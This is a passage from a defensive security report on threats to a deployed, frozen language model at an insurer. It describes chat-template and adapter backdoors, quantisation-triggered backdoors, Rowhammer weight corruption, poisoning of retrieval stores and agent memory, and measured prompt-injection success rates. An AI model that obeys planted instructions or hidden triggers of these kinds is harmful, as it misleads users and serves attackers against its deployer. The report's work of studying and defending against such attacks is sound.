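Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to the chat templates of real models without changing the weights. When a chosen phrase appears in the user's message, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction before the deployer's system prompt. Across 18 models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and did not measurably change when it was absent. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag an altered model that the team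 uploaded.

At the insurer, this could have the same effect as the backdoor from poisoned data. Scans of the weights would find nothing, because the weights are unchanged from the provider's release. A filter that searches claims for suspicious instructions would also miss the attack, because the claim contains only the phrase and the instruction comes from the template. In tests on agents, one defence cut the attack's success on a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any of its ordinary tasks.

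Attackers already use altered templates. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Two came from one account, which had hidden a remote-control program for Windows after the weights in the model file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that nothing triggered the hidden program until the account updated the template on November 26. From then on, the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and run the program. The other three models targeted coding agents. Whenever a user typed "What is", the template instructed the agent to download and run a script.

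A download doesn't necessarily mean a victim, despite the report's title. Five models in more than three million is a tiny share, though the scan could count only the techniques it recognised, in models that were still public. The timing of the November update is more worrying than the number of models. A deployer who inspected the file early in the month, and whose software then fetched updates automatically, would have received the malicious version without another inspection. Pinning the download to an exact revision prevents this.

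The attacker needs only to republish a modified copy. Deployers make this easy because, as Fogel and colleagues point out, providers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers make most of the smaller GGUF files that people run. But this backdoor is much easier to find than one in the weights, because a template is readable text. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template and comparing it line by line with the one in the provider's original repository. A firm that customises its template will always see differences, so it should compare against its own approved version.

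The configuration files and the tokeniser, which turns text into the numbers that a model reads and back again, need the same check as the weights. OWASP warns that a change to any file the model needs to run may introduce malicious behaviour or make the model worse, so hashing only the weights is not enough.

### Adapters with backdoors

A deployer can verify every file of a base model and then load a stranger's adapter on top of it. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, published in May, Lelle (2026) tested such an adapter on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The adapter classified user prompts as harmless or as prompt injection. Poisoned examples trained it to label an injection harmless whenever a reference to a particular internet standard came first.

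The adapter was meant to be a security filter, but with enough poisoned examples in its training set, anyone who knew the trigger could bypass it. With 10 poisoned examples, the attack worked on 1.7% of injections, no more often than with none. With 20 it worked on 73% on average, and with 25, about 4% of the training set, it worked every time. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at around 95%.

A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion weights, needed fewer poisoned examples, and five were enough for a 58% success rate. A statistic computed from the adapter's weights separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on the small model, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on the larger one. Running the adapter on prompts that began with various phrases was more reliable. On the small model, this caught 83 to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger.

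An attacker only needs to publish a malicious adapter that someone wants to use, and checking the base model's hash will not detect it. Deployers should treat an adapter as a model from a separate supplier and test it together with the base model.

### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory. In its simplest form, it rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size s:

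ŵ = s × round(w / s)

Quantisation rounds weights to fixed steps. With a step of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. In general, with step size s, every value between ŵ − s/2 and ŵ + s/2 rounds to ŵ, so many different full-precision models become the same quantised model. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a full-precision model that behaves well but misbehaves once the deployer quantises it.

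Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this on language models in 2024. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF files, and *AGENTQ* (2026) to agents.

In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) built translation models that swapped friend and enemy when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. They measured no swaps at full precision, but after quantisation the models reversed up to 85.02% of friend-or-foe identifications. The messages were synthetic, which they warn may have made the corruption easier to teach. How well an attack survived depended on the quantisation method and model type, not just the number of bits, so the attack is harder for an outsider who doesn't know which method the deployer will use.

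An attacker's uncertainty about a deployer's settings offers less protection than it used to. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only an adapter, changes neither the base model nor the quantisation method, and doesn't know the deployer's settings. The paper also cites attacks through a compromised quantisation tool, which can work even when the original model is not malicious.

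A tester can look for this kind of attack by comparing the model's answers before and after quantisation. Rounding always loses information, so some differences are innocent, but they shouldn't all favour the same outcome. The insurer should run its full set of tests on the exact version it will deploy, and repeat them if it changes the quantisation method. This testing is more likely to succeed than a search for a rare trigger. In the translation attack, the quantised model misbehaved on ordinary messages, so a tester who checked the right words would have noticed quickly.

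If the insurer converts the model itself, using a trusted tool and the provider's signed original, it is protected against a malicious converter but not against a malicious original. Researchers are also working on ways to remove malicious behavior from models, as in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026).

### Changes to stored weights

An intruder or a dishonest employee can still change a model after it is deployed. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* calls this direct runtime model poisoning, a term that also covers changes to the software that handles the model's inputs and outputs. The attacker needs write access to the model file, the server or that software. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that changing a few weights may have little noticeable effect, and that insiders with access to storage may leave few traces.

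A changed hash reveals an altered file, provided the attacker can't also change the recorded hash. The insurer should keep that record on a different system, controlled by a different person, and have the server refuse to load a file that doesn't match. Ordinary operation only requires reading the file, so hardly anyone needs permission to write to it. OWASP also recommends encryption and suggests a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that isolates the running model from the rest of the machine.

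### Memory faults in loaded weights

An attacker can change a model's weights in memory without altering the stored file. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip between 0 and 1. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) that many firms use to run models.

Flipping a single bit can ruin a model by making one weight far too large. A 16-bit floating-point (FP16) weight uses five bits for its exponent, which sets the scale of the number. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. That weight then dominates the calculations that depend on it.

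| Image model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one bit flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. Fewer attempts would have been enough, since the average loss passed 99% after eight. But the attack depends on which bit is flipped. Two of the four flips the team tried hit less important bits and made almost no difference, and none of the flips found could seriously damage 32-bit weights.

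In these tests, the attacker ran their own program on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible where customers take turns on one processor. The memory's error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, was off, as it is by default on such cards. Turning it on stopped the attack but reduced usable memory by about 6.5% and caused a slowdown of 3 to 10%.

ECC is no longer a complete defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte, enough for several to land close together. ECC can detect two flips in the same small block but not repair them, and it may miss or miscorrect three. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error crashed the GPU. The team also used the attack to give an ordinary user's program full control of the machine, which allows far more damage than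 flipping a bit in a weight.

According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21, and the exploit code was due for release on November 15. GPUThor had no CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws) when OSG (2026), a research computing network, sent out its advisory, so a deployer who tracks only CVE numbers could miss it. NVIDIA covers the attack in Security Notice 5873.

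ECC is still worth having, because it stops the weaker attacks and counts the errors it corrects. A rising count, uncorrectable errors and unexplained GPU resets can indicate an attack, although failing hardware also causes them. So can a sudden collapse in accuracy while the file's hash still matches, which the deployer can fix by reloading the weights. The main control is to keep untrusted programs off the GPU. Where customers must share one, *GPUHammer* reports that NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU mode, which divides the memory between them, blocks its attack on another customer's data.

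So far, the published experiments have flipped bits in image models on certain workstation GPUs. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory. For an insurer with its own locked-down server, bit flipping is a much smaller threat than downloading a tampered model file.

### How signatures and bills of materials work

A hash shows whether a file has changed, but a deployer who gets both the file and the hash from an attacker learns nothing from a match. A digital signature adds a check on who published the file. The OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced. It works as follows:

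1. The provider computes a hash of every file in the release, including the tokeniser and configuration files, and lists them in a manifest.
2. The provider signs the manifest with a private key. OpenSSF (2025) keeps the signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
3. The deployer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.
4. The deployer checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and that it belongs to the expected provider.

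A deployer checking a model's signature has to specify whose signature it expects. The attacker who imitated OpenAI could have signed the fake release with their own key, and that signature would have been valid. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, names the exact IBM identity to check for. NVIDIA signs its models to the same standard.

Even a correct signature proves only that the files are the ones the provider released. If somebody poisoned the training data, the provider will have unknowingly signed a poisoned model, and the signature will still be valid. The signature also stops applying when anyone quantises the model or merges an adapter into it. Whoever makes the new version needs to sign it and record which original it came from.

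An AI bill of materials lists a system's models and their versions, adapters, datasets, software libraries, suppliers and file hashes. It is most useful after a problem is discovered. If researchers report a malicious adapter, a deployer with a current list can find out in minutes which of its products use it. But the list's accuracy depends on whoever wrote it, and a supplier can leave out a dataset or not know about it. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof.

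### What a deployer can check and what a customer can only ask

A deployer that hosts its own model can carry out nearly all of these checks, but the customer of a hosted model has to request evidence from the host. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests asking for cryptographic proof that the infrastructure matches its declared configuration, signed records of the model's path from development to deployment, vulnerability scans, access logs and independent audits. A large host may refuse to share some of this with a small customer, and the assessment should then record what was withheld.

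| Point on the route | What a self-hosting deployer does | What a hosted customer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Uses the provider's own repository, pins the revision, verifies the signature and blocks code in model files | Where did the host get the model, and how did it verify the files? |
| Packaging | Compares the template, tokeniser and configuration with the originals; hashes and tests every adapter | Which adapters and templates are in use, and will customers hear about changes? |
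| Conversion | Converts from a verified original and tests the quantised version | At what precision does the model run, and did the safety tests use that version? |
| Storage | Restricts write access and checks the hash at every load | Who can change the weights, and does the server verify them before loading? |
| Memory | Keeps untrusted programs off the GPU, turns on ECC and follows NVIDIA's notices | Do customers share GPUs, and what separates them? |

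A firm that runs its own model on rented servers needs both columns because it controls the files but not the hardware. It may not be able to turn on ECC. The cloud provider that supplied three of the four GPU models Lin and colleagues tested didn't offer the option.

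## Poisoned documents, memory and instructions read at run time

A model whose files and hardware pass every check can still give answers that an attacker chose, because its output also depends on the context data, c. An attacker who changes this data can alter the model's behaviour for months without changing its weights.

Suppose the insurer's software now looks up similar past claims and relevant pages of the claims manual before the model sorts a new claim, and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model's weights do not change, but its input for one person's claim now includes text that other claimants wrote.

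### Where an attacker can write

OWASP divides retrieval into five stages:

1. The software ingests documents from places such as shared folders, tickets, emails and websites. Anyone who can edit one of these sources can write here, and so can anyone who can send the firm something that the software collects automatically.
2. It indexes the documents. It splits them into passages, computes an embedding for each (a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning), and stores the results in a vector index. Anyone with write access to the index can add passages or change the source and date attached to them.
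3. It retrieves passages for a query q. It gives every passage d a score, sim(E(q), E(d)), which measures how close the two embeddings are, and takes the k passages with the highest scores. An attacker normally can't write here, but can word a document so that it scores well on a chosen question.
4. It inserts those passages into the model's input, next to the system prompt and the user's question. Anyone who can edit the system prompt or the code that assembles the input can write here.
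5. The model generates an answer from whatever it received.

The index needs its own protection. A vector database left open by default, or an ingestion service with too many permissions, lets an attacker change what the system retrieves without altering the original documents. Staff who check the claims manual after a strange answer would therefore find nothing wrong with it.

An attacker may also gain by making a stage fail. If a permission check fails and the software continues with unfiltered or outdated results, the check no longer protects against the attack. OWASP recommends that each stage stop when a check fails.

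### How many planted passages an attacker needs

For a planted passage to work, the system must retrieve it and the model must then base its answer on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted five passages for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or send queries to the model. Text that met only the retrieval condition produced the chosen answer 3% of the time.

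The system in that test retrieved only five passages per question, so the planted ones usually filled all five places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. The 97% figure therefore applies when nearly everything the model reads is false.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, ran a harder test, with one planted passage per question in a collection of about 2.68 million. The four systems tested all used GPT-5-mini but handled the retrieved text differently. The table gives the share of questions on which each system adopted the false answer, counting only those it had answered correctly before the attack.

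| System | Ordinary wrong passage | Passage written to discredit correct sources |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval of ten passages | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate between ten copies of the model, one per passage | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive reading of about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

One planted passage is enough for an attack to succeed, but how often it succeeds depends heavily on the system's design. Letting the model search again roughly halved the success rate of the stronger attack. The debate system is a poor choice, at least as Korn built it, because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Recursive reading did best, but Korn can't say whether this was because the model reasoned better or because the planted passage had more correct passages to compete with.

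The column for ordinary wrong passages matters even to a firm that no one is attacking, because an outdated page in a manual can have the same effect. The three systems that retrieved ten passages at a time found an ordinary wrong passage for only about 61.5% of questions. When plain retrieval found one, the model adopted the error about half the time.

These figures may be too low for a company's own documents, because Korn kept only questions for which the system could find a correct passage among its first ten results. At the insurer, a single page might list the approved repair firms, and if someone changes that page, the model has no other source to compare it with.

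### False content and planted instructions

An attacker can plant a false statement or an instruction. At the insurer, a false statement planted in an old claim might be that the company approves a certain repair firm's invoices in advance. A planted instruction, a form of prompt injection, would tell the model to mark the claim as routine.

In the 2024 experiment, false content succeeded on 97% of questions and planted instructions on 62%. Much of that gap arose because the system retrieved the passages with instructions less often. On a second collection, where it retrieved both kinds almost every time, the figures were 99% and 93%, so models of that period followed planted instructions nearly as often as they accepted false content.

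False content is also hard to spot, which is a more lasting advantage. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt-injection filters on material that an agent might save to its memory. The best one, which used a language model with 70 billion weights, caught 84% of attacks with visible signs such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. It raised false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate from 68% to 62%.

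It isn't obvious how any filter could do much better from the text alone, because the sentence about the repair firm would look the same if it were true. To find the lie, the software or a member of staff has to compare the sentence with a record that the attacker can't edit.

### Long-term memory

An agent with long-term memory reads from a store at the start of a session and writes to it afterwards. If M is the memory and x is the user's request in session t, the cycle is

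c_t = R(M_(t−1), x_t)

M_t = U(M_(t−1), record of session t)

R retrieves entries from the memory M, and U updates it. The record of a session includes the emails and web pages that the agent read, so an outsider can get text into M without access to the memory itself. The agent may save something because the user asked it to, because its system prompt includes an instruction to keep useful facts, or because the software replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary.

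*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the false preference might send every later invoice to the attacker.

The team tested this by adding one poisoned text to a single tool result in the first session and then giving the agent ordinary tasks. They used 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, five open-source memory systems and the model GPT-5.6-Luna. Depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of sequences. When a second model refined the text for each memory system, the range rose to between 30.1% and 71.0%.

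The differences between memory systems were partly accidental. In one inspected run, Graphiti had stored the poisoned text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left it out. Finding a malicious entry in memory therefore doesn't prove that it influenced the agent. To check whether it could have, the deployer needs a record of what the agent retrieved.

A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack. In separate tests that mixed the four kinds of task, the team first filled the memory with about 48 sessions. One system, Letta, then never carried out the attacker's aim in a later session. Another, Memora, still did so at least once in 45% of sequences, but on only about 5% of later tasks. A newly installed agent with an almost empty memory may therefore be the easiest to poison.

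Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, in 3,240 test cases, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Poisoned text entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and HERMES's in 67%. Once there, it affected a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. Multiplying these averages gives an overall success rate of roughly 6% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it initiates a search. In many of the tests, the team gave the agent the poisoned text directly, so the rates in a real deployment could differ.

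Yang and colleagues also cite a Microsoft security report from February 2026 on people manipulating AI memory for profit, so the threat exists outside laboratories too.

### Stored system prompts

The software reads the system prompt from a configuration file, a database or an administration page and inserts it into every request without a retrieval step, so one edit can affect every user at once. OpenAI's edit to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025, described earlier, changed the product's behaviour quickly and for a good reason. Someone with stolen administrator credentials could make a harmful change just as quickly.

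OWASP lists system prompt storage among the data a deployer should protect, but gives no example of an attack on it. Tampering with the prompt should be fairly easy to catch, since the text is short and few people have any reason to change it. The insurer can keep every version, require a second person to approve each edit, and compare the prompt's hash with the approved one whenever the software loads it.

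That comparison covers only the stored copy. An altered chat template can add a hidden instruction later, and an agent like HERMES adds whatever is in its memory. So the insurer should also log the complete text that reaches the model and check samples of it.

### Comparison with poisoned training data

| | Poisoned training data | Poisoned context data |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts as long as the deployer uses those weights | Lasts until someone removes it, even if the deployer changes models |
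| Reach | Can affect every deployer of the model | Affects people whose requests draw on that store, from one user to all customers |
| Detection | Leaves no readable text in the weights; tests can miss it | Leaves readable text, but a plausible falsehood looks like any other entry |
| Removal | Requires retraining or a different model | Requires deleting the entry and everything derived from it |

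Replacing the model is a sensible response to a suspected backdoor, but it may do nothing against a poisoned document, because the new model reads the same document collection. Yang and colleagues found that texts refined against GPT-5.6-Luna also strongly affected agents running three other models.

How far a poisoned memory spreads depends on which agents and users share the memory store. OWASP describes a customer support system in which an attacker submits a request containing an invented return policy. One agent saves a summary to a shared store, and other agents then repeat the policy to other customers. If each customer had a separate memory, the attacker would have misled only the agent handling the attacker's account.

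Staff can delete a planted document, which they can't do with a backdoor. But OWASP warns that the document's passages, embeddings and cached answers can remain after the original is deleted.

Agents can also copy poison into new memories. With the refined texts and a memory system called A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poison got at least some of it from entries that the agent had written or altered after the original poisoned entry. Deleting only the original entry would not have removed these.

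### The dispute over the name

OWASP also uses "data poisoning" for tampering with a document collection. It describes retrieval as in-context learning, in which the model learns the material in the same step as it receives the question. On that view, false documents have much the same effect as false training examples.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish an attacker's control of training data from control of what the model reads at run time. They link the second to indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that the model reads while serving someone else. They classify "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection and cite *PoisonedRAG* as an example. Zou and colleagues, who wrote *PoisonedRAG*, say that their attack does not poison any training data, despite its name.

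Either name can mislead a deployer. The term "prompt injection" may lead a team to buy a filter that looks for commands, although the most successful passages in *PoisonedRAG* contained none. A team may also dismiss "data poisoning" because it doesn't train models. OWASP's summary matrix makes that mistake easier, since its only data poisoning entry covers training and fine-tuning data, and it has no row for tampering with the document store.

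NIST's division is safer for a frozen model because freezing the weights affects only the first kind of control. The assessment should still describe the threat plainly, for example as "someone changes the documents, memory or instructions that the model reads".

### What happens when the assessor skips the document store

In a hypothetical case, the insurer's assessor writes "not applicable, we do no training" under "data poisoning", and nobody asks who can write to the collection of past claims. Some months later, a customer files a small, genuine claim that includes the false sentence about the repair firm. The software indexes the claim as usual. When later claims mention the same firm, the system retrieves that sentence, and the model marks some of those claims as routine.

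When someone eventually notices the losses, the hash of the weights still matches the original. A backdoor scan and a search for trigger phrases also find nothing, because both run the model without the retrieved claims. The insurer might then buy a new model and get the same wrong answers from it.

The assessor could have avoided this by answering two of the questions in OWASP's decision tree separately: who trains the model, and whether the system inserts data into the model's input. The insurer's supplier trains the model, but the insurer's system does insert data, so the document store belongs in the assessment whatever the assessor decides about training.

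### Controls on what the model reads

Restricting who can write is the most dependable control, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a lie. Only the ingestion service should be able to write to the index, and only named staff should be able to edit the claims manual. The insurer can't stop claimants from writing claims, but it can store just the type of damage, the amount and the staff decision from each past claim, without the claimant's own words. For agents, OWASP recommends limiting which sessions and which other agents can read or write each part of memory. Dash and colleagues also recommend precise rules about what an agent may save, instead of a general instruction to remember anything useful.

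Provenance records make it possible to trace a bad answer. OWASP suggests recording the source, the writer, the time and the part of the store for every write to an agent's memory. The insurer should do the same for its documents, and log which passages the model received with each claim. The software can then treat a page of the manual as more reliable than a stranger's description of an accident, although a provenance record can't show that a statement is true. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists provenance, filtering and authorisation among several layers of defence.

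Before inserting a passage, the software can check that its hash matches that of the version staff approved. This catches tampering with the index, but not falsehoods already in the approved text. A content filter can also look for suspicious passages, but advertised results may overstate how well it works. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned retrieval and found that 12 did not report how often the defence blocks harmless documents at the setting it uses. They also rebuilt one filter, which missed 19% of planted passages in a standard test and 76% after they removed a telltale feature of the test passages.

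A buyer should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the same setting, measured on documents like its own. Fewer defences are sold for agents. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes defences against memory poisoning as an emerging area with limited dedicated work.

Some poison will get through, so the deployer needs a way to undo it. OWASP recommends an immutable log of memory changes, which lets staff reconstruct the store as it was at an earlier time. They can return it to its state before the first bad entry and then restore the legitimate entries made since. Anything the agent wrote in a session that retrieved the poison may repeat it, so the log has to record reads as well as writes to show which entries are suspect.

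The insurer can rehearse this before an incident by putting a harmless false statement into a test copy of the store and counting how many answers repeat it. It can then remove the statement using the normal procedure and ask the same questions again. If any answers still repeat it, the procedure missed a copy.

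## Attacks made through inputs and queries

Even if the insurer protects its files, hardware and document store, strangers can still send it claims, and many attacks require only that access. The attacker chooses inputs and studies outputs, much as a customer would, without changing the weights or anything the system has stored.

### Evasion

An evasion attack changes an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker starts with an input x that the model handles correctly and looks for a change d such that

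f(x + d) is wrong, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the attacker can make without, for instance, a person noticing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, describe the search as an optimisation in which the attacker looks for the d within that limit that makes the model's loss as high as possible. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, but evasion raises it by changing only the input, so it works just as well on a model that is no longer trained.

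An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows for every pixel of an image whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. OWASP's *Input threats* gives the formula for a well-known early method:

d = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

The attack changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss L. Each change has very little effect, but an image has many pixels, so the effects add up. In a much simplified model, the score might be a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights that average 0.01 in size. Changing every pixel by 0.01, or 1% of its range, can then shift the score by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15.

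An attacker who doesn't have the model's weights has to learn from its outputs. If the service shows a confidence score, the attacker can compare the scores of two nearly identical inputs to see which way the score moves, and many such pairs give a rough gradient. If the service shows only a label, the attacker has to find where the label changes, which is slower. OWASP estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about the model needs thousands of queries, while one who knows it fully needs about a tenth as many. A visible patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, may take only tens of queries.

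Attacks on text add or swap words, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 1%. In an example from OWASP, one extra word gets a phishing email past a detector without changing its message to the victim. A claimant could likewise reword a description of the same damage until the insurer's model classifies it as routine. This would be hard to distinguish from an honest person choosing words carefully.

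The attacker can also do the searching on a different model and submit only the finished input. This is called a transfer attack, and it needs no trial queries on the target at all. It tends to work better the more closely the practice model resembles the target, and for a model with public weights the attacker can practise on an exact copy. A fraudster who found out which model the insurer uses could do this at home. The insurer's system prompt and past claims would be missing from the rehearsal, so some inputs that worked at home would fail in practice. (Whoever planted a backdoor has no need to search, because they already know the trigger.)

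Because the weights are frozen, a successful attack keeps working until the deployer changes the model or the software around it. OWASP's query counts are only planning estimates, so the deployer should measure its own model's resistance. OWASP suggests doing this with tools such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, CleverHans and Foolbox.

### Prompt injection

Well-built database software keeps a command separate from the data it works on. A language model receives both in a single sequence of tokens and calculates each new token from all of them:

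p(next token | system prompt, documents, user's message; w)

Providers train their models to give the system prompt priority, but this is a learned tendency that ordinary code doesn't enforce. The model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in the data. An assistant that manages an inbox should notice when an email asks for a reply by Friday, but it shouldn't obey one that asks it to forward a month of internal messages to a stranger.

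In a direct injection the user is the attacker, whereas an indirect one arrives in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's August tests. Indirect attacks worked far more often, and several groups measured them in 2026:

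- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. To count, an attack had to cause a harmful action and also conceal it.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published test report on Claude Fable 5.1, includes a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from attacks used in such competitions.
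- *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents from several model families on a common set of tasks.
- *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web-browsing tasks.

| Source | What the attacker could do | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic, on GPT-5.6 Sol | Hide instructions in content that the agent processed | 3.77% of attempts |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Write attacks by hand, with a view of the whole conversation | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
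| Anthropic, on Gray Swan's benchmark | Make 15 attempts with attacks that had worked on several models | 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for the best model from another company, 24% to 53% for most others |
| *INFUSE* | Run the benchmark's attacks on undefended agents | 19.6% of runs on average |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Revise each attack up to 64 times | 30.66% to 95.41% of tasks, depending on the agent |

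The rates differ so much partly because the tests count different things. A rate per attempt is bound to be lower than a rate per task when the attacker gets 64 attempts at each task. The method of judging also affects the rate. In *INFUSE*, the share of runs judged compromised was 19.6% with a language model as the judge and 15.4% with fixed rules. The comparison between companies in Gray Swan's benchmark isn't quite even, because the recent Claude models ran with filters that can pass a request to an older model, and other companies' services may not have had similar protection.

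*BrowseSafe++* reports that the original wording of its attacks worked on only 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5, but the rate rose to 65.23% once the attacker could revise the wording in response to failures. A deployer who tests a model with a downloaded list of known attacks is measuring something close to the lower rate.

The attacker's aim also mattered. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, revised attacks worked on 40.57% of tasks when the aim was to change the agent's answer, but on 7.90% when the agent had to change something in the application. The insurer's model only gives an answer, so the higher figure is more relevant, although it comes from browsing the web rather than sorting claims.

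Freezing a model neither creates nor removes its vulnerability to prompt injection, but it keeps the provider's later improvements from reaching the deployer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm that has pinned Sol doesn't benefit until it switches to the newer model.

### Leaks of training data

Training makes the exact words of each example more probable. The model usually learns general patterns from this, but it sometimes memorises the text itself, especially if the text is unusual or appears many times. An attacker can then supply the beginning of the text and let the model continue. If the model gives each of the next 20 tokens of the text a probability of 0.99, it will produce all 20 about 82% of the time. At 0.5 per token, the chance is roughly one in a million.

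In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, showing that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis. In one common version, the attacker trains a similar model on similar data. Since the attacker knows which records went into that model, they can learn how its outputs differ between its training records and other records, and then look for the same difference in the target's outputs.

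Liu and colleagues tried to infer whether images had been in the training set of a small image classifier, and were right 66.4% of the time. They then combined this attack with evasion, using the amount of noise needed to change the model's answer as a further clue, and accuracy rose to 85.1%.

Such accuracy can make the attack look more useful than it is. Suppose only 1% of the people an attacker asks about were in the training data, and the method is right 85% of the time for members and non-members alike. Of every 10,000 people, it would correctly identify 85 members and wrongly label 1,485 others as members, so a positive result would be right only about 5% of the time. A positive result would be much more reliable for a person the attacker already had good reason to think was in the data.

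*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites 2021 research showing that an attacker can extract training data by having the model generate a large amount of text, then using membership inference to pick out passages that were probably in the training data. It also cites evidence that poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference.

A deployed model can leak data that the deployer had nothing to do with. Anyone who can query the product freely enough can extract what the model memorised during the provider's training. Freezing the weights stops the model from memorising anything new, including the deployer's own inputs, but it also preserves what it has already memorised. If a person asks for their record to be removed, the deployer can filter it out of the answers, but removing it from the model requires changing or replacing the weights.

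What an attacker can learn about the training data depends heavily on how the product presents its output. The insurer's model returns one category, so it can't reproduce a memorised letter as a free-text chatbot can, although a visible confidence score might still help with membership inference. Since the weights are public, an attacker interested in the provider's data would download them instead of targeting the insurer.

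### Copying or stealing the model

An attacker can copy a model by sending it queries, recording its answers, and training another model to give the same answers. The copy can behave much like the original even if its weights and design are different. OWASP says that the number of queries needed grows with the diversity of the inputs. Imitating a model that sorts insurance claims therefore takes far fewer queries than imitating a general-purpose assistant.

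Recovering the weights themselves is easy only for very simple models. If a model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs plus a constant, and the service reveals exact scores, n + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to work out every weight. Suppose instead that a private version of the insurer's model had 8 billion 16-bit weights, or 16 gigabytes. A service that returns one of four categories reveals at most 2 bits per query, so a million queries would yield no more than 250 kilobytes. That is far too little to reconstruct arbitrary weights, though it could be plenty for copying how the model sorts claims.

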